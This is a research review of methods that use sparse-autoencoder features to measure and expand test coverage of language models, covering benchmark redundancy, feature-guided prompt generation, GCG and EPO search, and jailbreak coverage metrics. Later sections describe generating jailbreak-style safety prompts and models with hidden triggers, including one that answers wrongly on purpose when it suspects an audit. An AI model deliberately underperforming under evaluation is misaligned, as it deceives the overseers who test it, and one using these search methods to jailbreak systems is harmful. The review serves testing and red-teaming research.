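Here *result(x)* is the benchmark's score for question *x*, from 0 to 1. If a feature has a value of 3 on a question the model gets right and 1 on a question it gets wrong, its model score is 0.75. The researchers then average this score over all benchmarks that activate the feature.

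Llama scored highest on features for programming, data handling and commitment to helping the user. It scored lowest on features for politely refusing requests, setting boundaries, dates and durations, palindromes, and addition. Bohacek and colleagues connect the difference between its scores for helping and refusing to sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user.

The low refusal score means only that Llama gave wrong answers to benchmark questions on which a refusal feature was active, not that it failed to refuse, since those questions didn't require a refusal. The researchers also acknowledge that a feature can score badly simply because it activates on hard questions.

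They call a feature a model gap if its score is below the same threshold of 0.007. If a feature activates on only one question and the model gets that question wrong, the feature scores 0 and counts as a gap. This may be why they found more than 8,000 gaps for Llama.

A method that reports so many gaps can easily rediscover known weaknesses. The researchers compared their results with AutoDetect, a system in which language models write and grade tests in 116 categories of mathematics, coding and instruction following. AutoDetect found Llama weak in 43 categories. Competency Gaps flagged 42 of them, but it also flagged all 73 others, and for Gemma it flagged all 116 categories. The agreement is therefore no evidence that the method can distinguish weak categories from strong ones.

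A direct experiment on Qwen3-4B is more informative, though small. After a feature labelled "Foreign languages, names" received a low score, the researchers wrote a logic problem with two unnamed people and a second version that named them Omar and Mahmoud. The model answered correctly in eight of ten runs without the names and three of ten with them. By Fisher's exact test, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 percent of the time. The experiment had no version with English names, so it can't separate the effect of foreign names from the effect of names in general.

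### The coverage saturation curve

*Qwen-Scope* uses features to estimate how many of a benchmark's questions a developer needs to run to rank a group of models. The direct way is to run every model on every question, then draw random subsets of *n* questions and check how closely each subset's ranking matches the full one. The Qwen Team measures agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they agree on half the pairs of models. A τ of 0.8 means 90 percent of pairs are in the same order.

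Averaging τ over every subset size gives what the team calls performance-based redundancy. It is high if small subsets already give nearly the full ranking. The feature-based version replaces τ with *c(n)*, the average share of the benchmark's features that *n* random questions activate:

```
performance redundancy  =  ( τ(1) + τ(2) + … + τ(N) ) / N
feature redundancy      =  ( c(1) + c(2) + … + c(N) ) / |F(D)|
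```

Plotted against *n*, *c(n)* gives the coverage saturation curve, which flattens early if the questions are repetitive.

For example, a benchmark might have three questions that activate features {1, 2}, {1, 2} and {1, 3}. One question covers two of the three features, so *c(1)* is 0.67. Coverage averages 0.89 for two random questions and is 1 for all three. These values sum to 2.56, and dividing by the three features gives a redundancy of 0.85.

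Unlike the performance measure, the feature measure doesn't require running a whole group of models. To test it, the Qwen Team computed both measures for 17 benchmarks of general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding, multilingual understanding and in-context reasoning. The performance measure used 26 pretrained checkpoints (saved versions of models) that differed in their amount of training and mix of training data. The two measures ranked the benchmarks similarly, with a Spearman rank correlation of about 0.85.

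### Could benchmark size explain the correlation?

Both measures tend to rise with the number of questions, so benchmark size alone could produce part of the correlation. If the three-question benchmark above contained every question twice, its feature redundancy would rise from 0.85 to 1.81. That increase is appropriate because the added questions are exact copies. But a developer can count questions without an SAE, so the features are useful only if they predict redundancy better than the question count does.

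Size also sets a minimum for feature redundancy. Each feature in the footprint appears in at least one of the *N* questions, and a random subset of *n* includes that question with probability *n/N*. So *c(n)* is at least *n/N*, and the sum in the formula is at least (*N* + 1)/2. The number of features in the denominator can't exceed the size of the dictionary. With 65,536 features and 50 active per question, the minimums are:

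| Benchmark | Questions | Lowest possible feature redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 0.010 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.010 |
| MMLU-Redux | 3,000 | 0.023 |
| SuperGPQA | 26,529 | 0.20 |

Performance redundancy rises with benchmark size because sampling error depends mainly on the number of questions in the subset. Suppose two models differ by 2 percentage points overall and get different results on a fifth of the questions. A random half of a 198-question benchmark would rank them correctly only about 74 percent of the time, while a random half of SuperGPQA would almost always do so.

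The number of questions also matters. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) used published results from hundreds of models to test several ways of shrinking benchmarks. Comparing models of similar ability often took as many as 250 questions, and with that many, random selection did about as well as the more elaborate methods. A set of 250 questions is larger than all of GPQA-Diamond but less than 1 percent of SuperGPQA.

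Size can't fully explain the 0.85 correlation, though. The Qwen Team points out that GSM8K is more redundant than MMLU-Redux on both measures despite having fewer than half as many questions, and that SuperGPQA's redundancy is relatively low. These examples show that question content matters, but they don't show how much of the correlation would remain if the benchmarks were the same size. Recomputing both measures on 198 questions drawn from each benchmark could test this.

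The correlation is also uncertain because it rests on only 17 benchmarks. A standard approximation gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.95. The interval is probably too narrow, since the approximation assumes the benchmarks are independent, but four of them are versions of MMLU.

### Are 26 checkpoints enough?

The checkpoints appear to come from the Qwen Team's own pretraining runs, so they probably share much of their design and data. Performance redundancy depends on the models being compared as well as on the benchmark. A few questions may be enough to rank checkpoints if some have had far more training than others, but finished models of similar strength are harder to separate. Yauney and colleagues found that, with 25 questions from MMLU-Pro, 51 percent of comparisons between instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters were unlikely to be preserved.

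Research on other ways of shrinking benchmarks gives more reason for caution. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) tested selection methods on model families, score ranges and newer models that were not used to choose the questions. Methods that learned from earlier models' results did worse than random selection in every case. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) used weaker models to choose questions and then tested the strongest 30 percent, and all but one of the structured methods did worse than random selection.

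Feature redundancy isn't fitted to model results, so it may avoid this failure. But the evidence that it works comes from one group of checkpoints, and the SAE also comes from a Qwen model. A convincing test would use the same SAE to predict redundancy for models from several other developers.

### Overlap between benchmarks

*Qwen-Scope* also compares benchmarks with each other and finds that MATH activates 63 percent of the features that GSM8K activates, while GSM8K activates only 10 percent of MATH's. Both percentages describe the same shared features, so MATH must activate about 6.3 times as many features in total as GSM8K. Competition mathematics is broader than school arithmetic, but MATH's standard test set is also nearly four times as large as GSM8K's, which raises its last-token count.

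The 63 percent overlap also needs a baseline. If MATH activated 40 percent of the dictionary, it would activate about 40 percent of a randomly chosen set of features. Measuring MATH's overlap with an unrelated benchmark of GSM8K's size would show how much of the 63 percent reflects shared mathematics.

The team tested whether benchmarks with similar features also rank models similarly. For each pair of benchmarks, they divided the number of shared features by the size of the smaller footprint, then compared this overlap with the correlation between model scores. Across 28 pairs, feature overlap and performance similarity had a Pearson correlation of 0.684.

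General ability obscures this relationship, because a model with more training tends to improve at everything. The team therefore used MMLU scores as a stand-in for general ability and removed their influence:

```
adjusted r(A, B)  =  ( r(A,B) − r(A,M) · r(B,M) ) / √( (1 − r(A,M)²) · (1 − r(B,M)²) )
```

Here *r* is the correlation between model scores on two benchmarks, and *M* is MMLU. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.90 with each other and with MMLU, their adjusted correlation is 0.47. This adjustment raised the correlation between feature overlap and performance similarity to 75.5 percent, and the rank correlation from 60.7 to 71.3 percent.

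This is better evidence that feature overlap reflects specific skills than the raw figure is. However, the 28 pairs come from only eight benchmarks, so they are not independent, and one unusual benchmark affects seven of them. Three of the eight are coding benchmarks with closely overlapping features, and these three alone could account for some of the correlation.

### Ranking models is different from finding faults

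The Qwen Team concludes from GSM8K's overlap with MATH that a suite containing MATH can drop GSM8K with little loss of information for telling models apart. The team limits its redundancy measure to this purpose, ranking models efficiently during development, and says that high redundancy does not make a benchmark bad. Looking for faults is a different purpose, and *ProEval* (2026), for example, treats estimating a model's performance and discovering its failures as separate aims.

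Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and every model gets the same ten questions about drug doses wrong. Removing those ten doesn't change the ranking, because they add nothing to any model's score, but it does remove the only evidence of a dangerous fault that all the models share. A subset of a benchmark can therefore preserve the ranking and still be a poor safety test.

A benchmark can stop being useful for ranking models before they have mastered it, as GSM8K did. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked 300 GSM8K questions, removed 26 that were badly written and corrected the answer to one. They did the same for parts of 14 other benchmarks. Many apparent model errors were errors in the benchmarks, but on most of the cleaned sets, no leading model of the time answered every question correctly. When asked which of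 two events happened second, several models named the first more than 85 percent of the time.

Newer models are much stronger but still inconsistent on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 groups of four closely related prompts that differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single attempt. When a model had to answer all four prompts in a group correctly four times each, the average fell to 85.8 percent. These figures don't carry over directly to ordinary text benchmarks, because the researchers kept only prompts that some model had failed, and 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

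The prompts in such a group would probably activate nearly the same features, so a feature-based measure would class most of them as redundant. One prompt from each group might be enough to rank the models. But a tester who kept only one prompt per group couldn't tell whether a model that answers it correctly would fail when the names change.

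## How can tests be generated for features that no test has activated?

The quickest way to find prompts that activate missing features is often to use existing text. Under FAC, a feature counts as missing only if at least one text in the anchor set activates it, so the tester can look up that text and, if it works as a prompt, add it to the suite. Generating new text is useful when the anchor text is unsuitable, when one prompt per feature isn't enough, or when there is no anchor set.

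There are two main ways to produce text that activates a feature no test has activated. A tester can have a language model write text that fits the feature's label, then check with the SAE whether the feature activates. The tester can also alter a text token by token, keeping the changes that raise the feature's activation. Researchers developed both methods mostly to produce training data or to understand features, so a tester has to adapt them.

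### FAC Synthesis

Li and colleagues write text from labels, in a method they call FAC Synthesis:

```
missing = relevant features active in the anchor set but not in the current data
for each missing feature i:
    write n candidate texts from the label of i
    strong = the candidate with the highest value of i
    weak   = the candidate with the lowest value of i
    write m new texts, using strong and weak as examples
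    keep new texts in which i exceeds the threshold δ, highest values first
```

The generator, which writes the texts, is by default Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model whose activations the SAE takes as input. A label alone doesn't show which part of the description matters. The two examples narrow this down because the generator wrote both from the same label, but one activates the feature more strongly.

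GPT-4o mini labelled feature 2039, one of the missing toxicity features, as inquiries about robbery and burglary, and the generator wrote candidate questions from that label. As an invented example, suppose one candidate is about who would be easy to rob and has a value of 3, while another is about how the police investigate burglaries and has a value of 0.2. The first would become the strong example and the second the weak one, which suggests that the feature responds more to planning a theft than to crime as a topic. The published output of the second step is a question about what to steal from a rich neighbour without getting caught.

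The ten passages behind the label contain only five different texts, all about choosing a person or place to steal from. The label is broader than that. A question about the legal penalties for burglary would fit it but might not activate the feature, so the SAE check at the end of the loop is necessary.

To measure what the pair of examples adds, Li and colleagues compared this two-step method with a one-step version that writes texts from the label alone. The table gives the share of missing features that the generated texts activated:

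| Task | Missing features | One-step, δ = 0 | Two-step, δ = 0 | One-step, δ = 2 | Two-step, δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | 214 | 69.6% | 81.8% | 31.8% | 40.7% |
| Predicting preferred answers | 312 | 76.6% | 87.8% | 38.1% | 42.0% |
| Following instructions | 2,004 | 85.2% | 91.4% | 47.4% | 52.9% |
| Sycophancy | 5 | 60.0% | 80.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Survival instinct | 7 | 42.9% | 71.4% | 14.3% | 42.9% |

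For toxicity at a threshold of 0, the two-step method activated 26 more features than the one-step method. The differences for sycophancy and survival instinct are only one or two features each, although they look large.

Some of the gain may come from extra attempts. The two-step method generates *n* texts to find its examples and *m* more afterwards. If each text had a 10 percent chance of activating the feature, the chance that at least one text would activate it would be 65 percent with ten texts and 88 percent with twenty. The comparison therefore isolates the value of the examples only if the one-step method also generated *n* + *m* texts.

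Repeating the loop may activate a smaller share of the missing features, possibly because the first round has already dealt with the easier ones. After training a model on a first batch of generated texts, Li and colleagues found 113 missing features and wrote new texts for them. The new texts activated 72 of these features, or 63.7 percent.

In the main toxicity experiment, 39 of the 214 features stayed inactive. A feature may stay inactive because its label is wrong, or because it responds to something that a generator rarely writes on request. A tester can use the anchor texts that activate the feature to help find out which explanation applies.

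### Qwen-Scope's safety prompts

The Qwen Team uses a similar method to produce safety training data. It starts with WildJailbreak, a training set of direct and disguised prompts, some harmful and some harmless. The team runs a sample through the SAE and records which features activate. A judge model then uses each feature's description to score, from 0 to 1, how useful the feature would be for safety training. Features above a cut-off become targets. The team prioritizes those that the sample never activates, and with a larger budget it can also include those that the sample rarely activates.

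GPT-4 turns each description into a direct request and rewrites the request in one or more jailbreak styles while keeping its intent. A second model, mainly GPT-3.5, writes a refusal if the request is harmful and an ordinary answer if it is harmless. The team then runs each prompt through Qwen3-8B and keeps it only if the target feature activates at layer 30.

*Qwen-Scope* reports that these prompts activated 99.74 percent of the target features. It compares the prompts, at an equal budget, with examples drawn from WildJailbreak and with safety prompts that GPT-4 wrote without feature descriptions. Coverage rose only gradually with the WildJailbreak examples, and the prompts written without descriptions left a substantial part of the target features inactive. The paper plots both results but gives no exact figures for them in the text.

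The comparison favours the feature-driven method in two ways. Its prompts were kept only if they passed a check for feature activation, which is what coverage measures, while the other prompts were not checked. The budget also appears to count only the finished examples, leaving out prompts that failed the check. Natural sampling was at a further disadvantage if many of the target features were ones that a sample of the same corpus had already failed to activate. A stricter baseline would be to generate many more random safety prompts than needed, run them all through the SAE and keep the subset with the highest coverage. Comparing against it would show how much the feature descriptions add beyond filtering.

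The 99.74 percent figure isn't comparable to the 81.8 percent that Li and colleagues report, because the Qwen Team's denominator includes targets that the original sample already activated. The *Qwen-Scope* SAEs also allow more active features per token, which makes a threshold of 0 easier to exceed.

### Searching for text directly

Search methods don't need a label for the feature. They start from some text and replace one token at a time to raise the feature's value. Trying every replacement would take too long, since a 30-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allow about 3.8 million single-token changes. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), originally a method for finding jailbreak prompts, uses the model's gradient to estimate how each replacement would change the feature's value. It then tests the most promising replacements on the model and keeps the best one.

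The result is often gibberish. Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO) therefore also rewards fluent text. It looks for the text *t* with the highest score:

```
score(t)  =  f(t) + (λ/n)·(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_n)
```

Here *f(t)* is the feature's value, *n* is the number of tokens, and *pᵢ* is the probability that the language model assigns to token *i* given the text before it. Unexpected tokens have low probabilities, which reduce the score, and the weight λ determines by how much. Suppose text A has a feature value of 10 and an average log probability of −8, while text B has 7 and −4. With λ at 0.5, A scores 6 and B scores 5. With λ at 1, A scores 2 and B scores 3. EPO runs with a range of weights and returns a set of texts, from nonsense that activates the feature strongly to fluent text that activates it less.

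In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested these methods on 205 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They chose the features by hand to vary in how often they activate, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages. Each method had to produce text that activated a feature as strongly as possible and had a cross-entropy (average negative log probability per token) between 3 and 9. This range matches human writing, and text with lower values is often repetitive. On a subset of texts, people's fluency ratings agreed with the cross-entropy measure, with a correlation of 0.94.

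The researchers also developed two variants of EPO to make its output more fluent. Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist shows the current texts to GPT-4o and adds the texts GPT-4o suggests to the search. Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting keeps the quarter of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly and a random selection of the others, then has another language model fill in the rest. Both let the search change several tokens at once, which helps when no single replacement would improve the text.

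For comparison, GPT-4o wrote prompts from each feature's automatic description and from the corpus passages that activate it most strongly. The table shows how often each method reached a higher feature value than GPT-4o's text and than the strongest corpus passage:

| Method | Higher than GPT-4o | Higher than the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 97.3% | 95.1% |
| EPO-Assist | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 98.6% | 96.9% |
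| GCG | 82.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | – | 17.3% |

Optimisation follows the feature's actual value, while GPT-4o has to infer what the feature responds to from a description and examples, both of which can mislead. The corpus passages that activate one feature most strongly mention recent celebrities, but EPO found that famous people from the past activate it more. Another feature responds mostly to the number "1", but GPT-4o followed its description, which suggests something else.

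The benchmark rewards the highest value, while coverage requires only a value above the threshold. Many of GPT-4o's weaker texts may have been enough for coverage, so these results don't mean that it failed to activate 97 percent of the features. A newer model that could read the feature's value after each attempt and try again would probably do better.

The benchmark also leaves out features that are active on fewer than 0.001 percent of tokens, because results for them could be hard to interpret. Features that a large test suite has missed are likely to be rare, so the methods may do worse on them than on the benchmark's 205 features.

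### Where generation fails

Wrong summaries are the most obvious problem for methods that generate tests from them. Li and colleagues replaced the summaries of 20 percent of their features with those of randomly chosen features, and coverage fell from 175 features to 151. About 43 of the 214 missing features would have had a wrong summary. If the features with correct summaries activated at the usual rate, roughly 11 of the 43 activated without one. Some coverage at a threshold of 0 therefore seems to be accidental. Truncating 20 percent of the summaries lowered coverage only to 169 features.

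A correct label can still lead to narrow tests. To grade a label, interpretability researchers have a model write sentences that fit it, then count how many activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) instructs the model to write natural sentences of 15 to 30 words with varied subjects and scenarios. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out that such sentences can miss some of the situations in which a feature activates. Given the label "stop", a model might write only sentences with "don't stop" and none with "won't stop". The coverage count doesn't show this gap, because a feature counts as covered once a single test activates it.

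Generated text can also activate a feature through a superficial cue. One of the sycophancy features that Li and colleagues targeted activates on openings such as "Sure, I'd". In the text generated for it, an art professor asks for agreement that AI-generated images don't deserve the same status as human art, and suggests that the model act as if it were saying "Sure, I'd be happy to agree". The professor's credentials and firm opinion may well make a model more likely to flatter, but the feature probably activates because the generator copied in the phrase, so its activation isn't evidence of that effect. Similarly, a text for one of the survival-instinct features copies two insults word for word from the passages that activate the feature. A tester can check whether the copied words cause the activation by paraphrasing them and measuring the feature again.

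Some features may have no meaning for a test generator to write about. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) reran a published method for choosing features that help a model resist jailbreaks. Of the 25 features the method selected, 21 depended on a token's position instead of the surrounding text. Strengthening these features helped the model refuse, but they would be poor test targets because a generator might activate them just by changing where words appear in the prompt.

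Search methods avoid the problem of bad labels but are more likely to produce unnatural text. In another part of *ContextBench*, the task was to rewrite one sentence of a story so that the model would call a politician's healthcare plan "rash" instead of "sound". EPO produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache", which makes the medical meaning of "rash" more likely. The score improved, but the sentence has nothing to do with a hasty plan. Graham and colleagues note that such shortcuts can reveal what the model or the feature actually responds to.

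Whether an odd prompt belongs in a test suite depends on whom the tester is worried about. Ordinary users will almost never type a string of unrelated words, so a failure on one is weak evidence about everyday use. But an attacker can copy and paste the string, so the same failure matters when testing jailbreak resistance. Reporting coverage separately for natural and optimised prompts would help, because readers of a single figure could miss that only nonsense activates some features.

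Search can also fail to find the right text. Graham and colleagues used models with hidden triggers, such as a password that makes the model give wrong answers. They optimised for the bad output without using any knowledge of the trigger. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1 percent of attempts and never recovered passwords of two or three tokens, probably because part of a password has no effect, so partial progress can't guide the search.

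A better internal target made a large difference for one model, which gave wrong answers when the prompt suggested that someone was auditing it. Searching for prompts that produced wrong answers never recovered this trigger. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to detect the trigger, and used the probe's output as the search target instead. The resulting prompts made the model give wrong answers on purpose nearly 100 percent of the time. A suitable SAE feature could serve the same purpose as the probe, which is encouraging for feature-guided testing. But the researchers needed examples of the trigger to train the probe, and a tester looking for unknown faults won't have them.

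### From training examples to tests

A training example contains a prompt and the response the developer wants the model to learn, while a test contains a prompt, the response the model actually gives, and a judgement of that response. FAC Synthesis and *Qwen-Scope* check whether a feature activates on the prompt. Activation is one reason to include the prompt in a test suite, but it doesn't show whether the model will behave well.

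Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, make a similar distinction for classifiers that read activations. They argue that recognising harmful requests isn't enough, and that researchers also need evidence that the classifier predicts the model's responses. One classifier that read only activations on the prompt predicted Llama's behaviour with an AUROC of 0.983, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so these activations can contain a great deal of information about the response. But the researchers still needed a judge to label actual responses to train and check the classifier.

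The *Qwen-Scope* method labels each prompt as harmful or harmless, and a tester can reuse these labels to decide whether the model should refuse. Harder cases need a clearer rule. For a feature about cheating, Li and colleagues generated a text with a question about how people cheat on tests without getting into trouble, followed by a request for a story about it. A model could refuse, write a harmless story, or write a story that contains a workable method. The feature's value doesn't determine which of these are failures, so the tester has to decide that in advance.

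Some choices that make sense for training data can weaken a test suite. FAC Synthesis keeps the texts with the highest feature values. If the feature represents a harmful topic, these will probably be the most blatant requests, which are the easiest for a safety-trained model to refuse. The *Qwen-Scope* method discards any jailbreak version that no longer activates the target feature. These prompts may be the ones a tester needs most, because the harmful request is the same but the usual internal sign of it is missing. Features that are strongly active on harmful prompts are often inactive on the jailbreak versions, so the method could regularly discard such prompts. A tester can keep them in the suite without counting them towards coverage.

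Tests must also stay separate from training data. If a developer trains a model on texts written for its missing features and then tests it with texts from the same generator, a good result may only show that the model has learned the generator's style. A test that uses a different generator, or prompts written by people for the same features, would be more independent. Whether training on generated texts makes models safer is a separate question from whether testing with them finds more faults.

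### Red-teaming guided by features

A red-teaming system could take a list of features that no test has activated, write attacks for each one and grade the model's answers. No published system appears to do all of this, though several do part of it.

The closest established methods choose their targets from categories that people have defined. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that without such targets, a search that rewards only harmfulness can keep selecting one effective family of attacks. Rainbow Teaming, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes, addresses this with a grid of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. The system favours cells where its best prompts are still weak, and a language model rewrites an existing prompt to fit the chosen cell. A new prompt that is too similar to the old one isn't evaluated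 further.

Missing features could replace the risk categories in such a grid. The search might then cover subjects that nobody thought to list, but the grid would be much larger. With ten attack styles, the 1,758 safety features in the inventory by Weng and colleagues would give 17,580 cells instead of 100. Many of the added cells would probably be near-duplicates or have unreliable labels.

*Towards Interpretable Red-Teaming*, a 2025 hackathon project by devinajain595196, proposed showing SAE features to human red-teamers. The project compared features on 1,034 successful jailbreaks and 2,000 harmless conversations, and trained a classifier to recognise the patterns associated with success. A dashboard then shows the red-teamer which features a draft prompt activates, including those linked to refusal, and estimates the prompt's chance of success. The write-up reports that this made red-teaming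 five times more efficient, but the figure is based on 15 prompts and has no directly comparable baseline. Professional red-teamers who gave feedback warned that the tool might overfit to known attacks and create false confidence. The dashboard leads people towards patterns that have worked before, whereas coverage-guided testing would use a list of missing features to lead them to areas they haven't tried.

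*AuditBench* (2026) gives features to an AI agent that investigates whether a model has a hidden behaviour. One of the agent's tools returns labelled features that are active on 50 fixed prompts, after a language model has filtered out those about syntax and other low-level patterns. The agent can use the labels as clues about what to ask next. But the tool returns only features active on the fixed prompts, so the agent can't use it to find out which features its own questions have failed to activate.

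Some evidence on whether coverage can guide test generation comes from older, neuron-based measures. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) used neuron coverage to guide changes to the inputs of several language models, including GPT-2 and a Llama model. The abstract reports that this guidance produced 4.56 percent more inputs that fooled the models, while the introduction gives the increase as 3.35 percent. Features may be a better guide than neurons, but showing that would require a similar experiment that runs the same generator for the same number of prompts, with and without the list of missing features, and uses a judge to count the harmful answers.

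## Does higher feature coverage lead to finding more harmful behaviour?

Nobody appears to have tested this directly. A direct test would draw many suites of the same size from one large pool of red-teaming prompts, with the prompts chosen so that some suites activate far more SAE features than others. The tester would run every suite on the same model, have a judge mark the harmful answers, and count the distinct harmful behaviours each suite found. Fifty answers explaining how to pick the same lock would count once. If the suites with higher coverage found more behaviours, coverage would be a useful guide to choosing tests.

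The existing evidence is indirect. One group has related feature coverage to how well a model learns from training data. Others have studied harmful prompts, but measured the coverage of neurons or other internal directions instead of SAE features. Their results suggest that coverage tracks the variety of a test suite fairly well, and in a few experiments it also helped researchers find successful attacks.

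### Why the suites must be the same size

If coverage counts each feature as either activated or not, adding a prompt to a suite can't lower its coverage or the number of failures it finds. Larger suites therefore tend to have higher coverage and find more failures, even if the two are otherwise unrelated.

Suppose every prompt in a pool has a 2 percent chance of producing a harmful answer, whichever features it activates. Suites of 100, 500 and 1,000 prompts will produce about 2, 10 and 20 harmful answers, and their coverage might be 40, 65 and 75 percent. Coverage and the number of harmful answers rise together, but a tester who swapped prompts to raise the 500-prompt suite's coverage would still find about 10 harmful answers.

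In ordinary software, Inozemtseva and Holmes found that the link between coverage and bug-finding weakened once they controlled for the number of tests. Some of the relationship remained, so their result doesn't show that coverage is worthless. But if feature coverage correlated with finding harmful behaviour across prompt suites of different sizes, that would be weak evidence that coverage helps, because the number of prompts could explain the correlation.

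A fair comparison may need to match the length of the prompts as well as their number. With maximum pooling, a request hidden in a 500-word story will usually raise coverage more than the bare request because the prompt is longer. A fair comparison would also count the computing time spent choosing prompts, since a tester could use that time to run more of them instead.

### Better training data

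The highest correlation reported for feature coverage comes from an experiment on training data. Li and colleagues trained toxicity detectors on different datasets and compared each dataset's FAC with the detector's AUPRC, a score that is high when the detector ranks toxic texts above harmless ones. The correlation was 0.95, and the rank correlation was 0.90.

The main comparison includes eight synthetic datasets, one from FAC Synthesis and seven from other methods. If the correlation is based on these eight, a standard approximation gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.74 to 0.99. Five of the eight detectors scored between 49 and 53 percent, so the correlation would depend heavily on the other three, which scored 44.2, 58.8 and 62.6 percent. The highest score came from FAC Synthesis, which generates texts specifically to raise coverage.

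Another of their experiments better separates the effect of coverage from the effect of dataset size. They generated texts for 30, 60, 90 or 100 percent of the missing features, keeping the total at 200 texts. Detection improved with each increase in coverage. When they held coverage fixed and added more texts, detection improved relatively little. For training a toxicity detector, covering more features seems to help more than adding examples of the same ones.

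Li and colleagues report the same pattern on their other tasks. Accuracy at predicting which answer people prefer rose from 62.9 percent for the baseline to 76.2 percent with FAC Synthesis. On an instruction-following test, the share of answers that a judge preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for length, rose from 1.8 to 20.3 percent. When researchers adjusted the model's activations, the method also increased their control over sycophancy and survival instinct, by 24 points for one and 42 for the other.

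The gains were much smaller for mathematics and programming. Across three models, accuracy on GSM8K rose by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points, and the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved at the first attempt rose by 0 to 1.5 points. Li and colleagues suggest that such tasks depend on processes spread over several layers, which a single layer's features capture poorly. Harmful behaviour that takes many steps, such as an agent sabotaging software, might be similarly hard to cover.

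The size of the benefit also depends on the set-up. In an experiment with three base models, the generated texts raised the Llama detector only from 39.0 to 49.1 percent, no better than most of the earlier methods in the main comparison. The same experiment found large gains for Mistral and Qwen models, although the features came from Llama. For the Qwen model, Llama's features worked better than Qwen's own, by 1.6 to 5.1 points. A tester might therefore use one model's dictionary to find gaps and write prompts for another model, but so far the evidence comes only from training.

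Prompts that improve a detector's training data won't necessarily reveal failures in a chat model. For example, 200 requests for help with burglary would fill a gap in the training data of a detector that had never seen any, but a chat model might refuse them all. Conversely, a reworded request on a topic the test suite already covers might get a harmful answer without activating any new feature. The toxicity score also measures how well a model recognises toxic text, not how often it writes any.

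The same applies to the safety prompts in *Qwen-Scope*. Either group could measure how many faults its prompts expose by running them on the model before training and counting the harmful answers. It could then compare that count with the count from an equal number of prompts written without using features.

### Coverage of safety directions

*RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a coverage measure designed specifically for jailbreak testing. Like feature coverage, it counts directions in the space of activation vectors, but it finds them without an SAE.

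They start with a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, balanced across categories of harm, and record the model's activation vectors in four middle layers. Principal component analysis then finds the directions along which these vectors differ most, and the researchers keep the top 64. A prompt's value for direction *j* is:

```
f_j(x)  =  v_j · ( h(x) − μ )
```

Here *h(x)* is the prompt's activation vector, *μ* is the average vector of the calibration set, and *v_j* is the direction. Many of the directions seem interpretable. The prompts with the highest values on one direction are requests for help with fake news and manipulated reviews, while those on another are requests for ways to make weapons at home. However, 64 directions are far coarser than a dictionary of 65,000 features, and prompts unlike those in the calibration set did not influence which directions were chosen.

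RACC consists of six coverage criteria, each expressed as a share:

| Criterion | What counts as covered |
|---|---|
| Safety Feature Coverage | A direction whose value exceeds 5 for at least one prompt |
| Top-K Feature Coverage | A direction that is among the two strongest for at least one prompt |
| Feature Intensity Coverage | One of ten value ranges for each direction, if at least one prompt falls in it |
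| Semantic Cluster Coverage | One of 32 clusters of calibration prompts, if it is the nearest cluster to at least one test prompt |
| Pairwise Concept Coverage | A pair of directions that both exceed 2.5 for the same prompt |
| Cluster Boundary Coverage | A cluster that is the nearest to at least one test prompt lying more than 8 units from its centre |

The first criterion corresponds directly to feature coverage. The pairwise criterion checks for combinations of concepts, like the feature pairs that pointed to gaps in MMLU.

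Wei and colleagues set three requirements for a safety coverage measure. Paraphrases of existing prompts should add little coverage, harmless prompts should add little, and successful jailbreaks should add more than ordinary harmful prompts. To check these, they added the same number of prompts of each type to a base suite and measured the change in coverage. They used two sets of harmful prompts, SorryBench and ORBench, and three chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. The table gives average increases for the six RACC criteria and for five neuron-based measures:

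| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful prompts | 5.8% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Paraphrases | 1.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.8% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.7% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 12.9% |

Harmless prompts raised coverage on the neuron measures more than successful jailbreaks did, which is the wrong order. RACC gave the intended order on both datasets. This is good evidence that choosing safety-related directions removes much of the irrelevant variation, and it supports counting only target features in an SAE dictionary.

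The evidence that jailbreaks raise coverage more than other harmful prompts is weaker. On SorryBench, ordinary harmful prompts produced about three quarters of the increase that jailbreaks did, so most of the increase came from having more harmful prompts. The researchers also varied each criterion's settings on Vicuna-7B. At the default settings, ordinary harmful prompts raised coverage more than jailbreaks in 10 of 12 comparisons, but the researchers write that jailbreaks consistently raised it more.

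A harmless question can score well on coverage. In one suite, the prompt that raised pairwise coverage the most was "Can you explain your approach to protecting user data from hackers?" It activated 24 directions together, which gives 276 pairs. The question touches on hacking, privacy and data theft, but a truthful answer would harm nobody.

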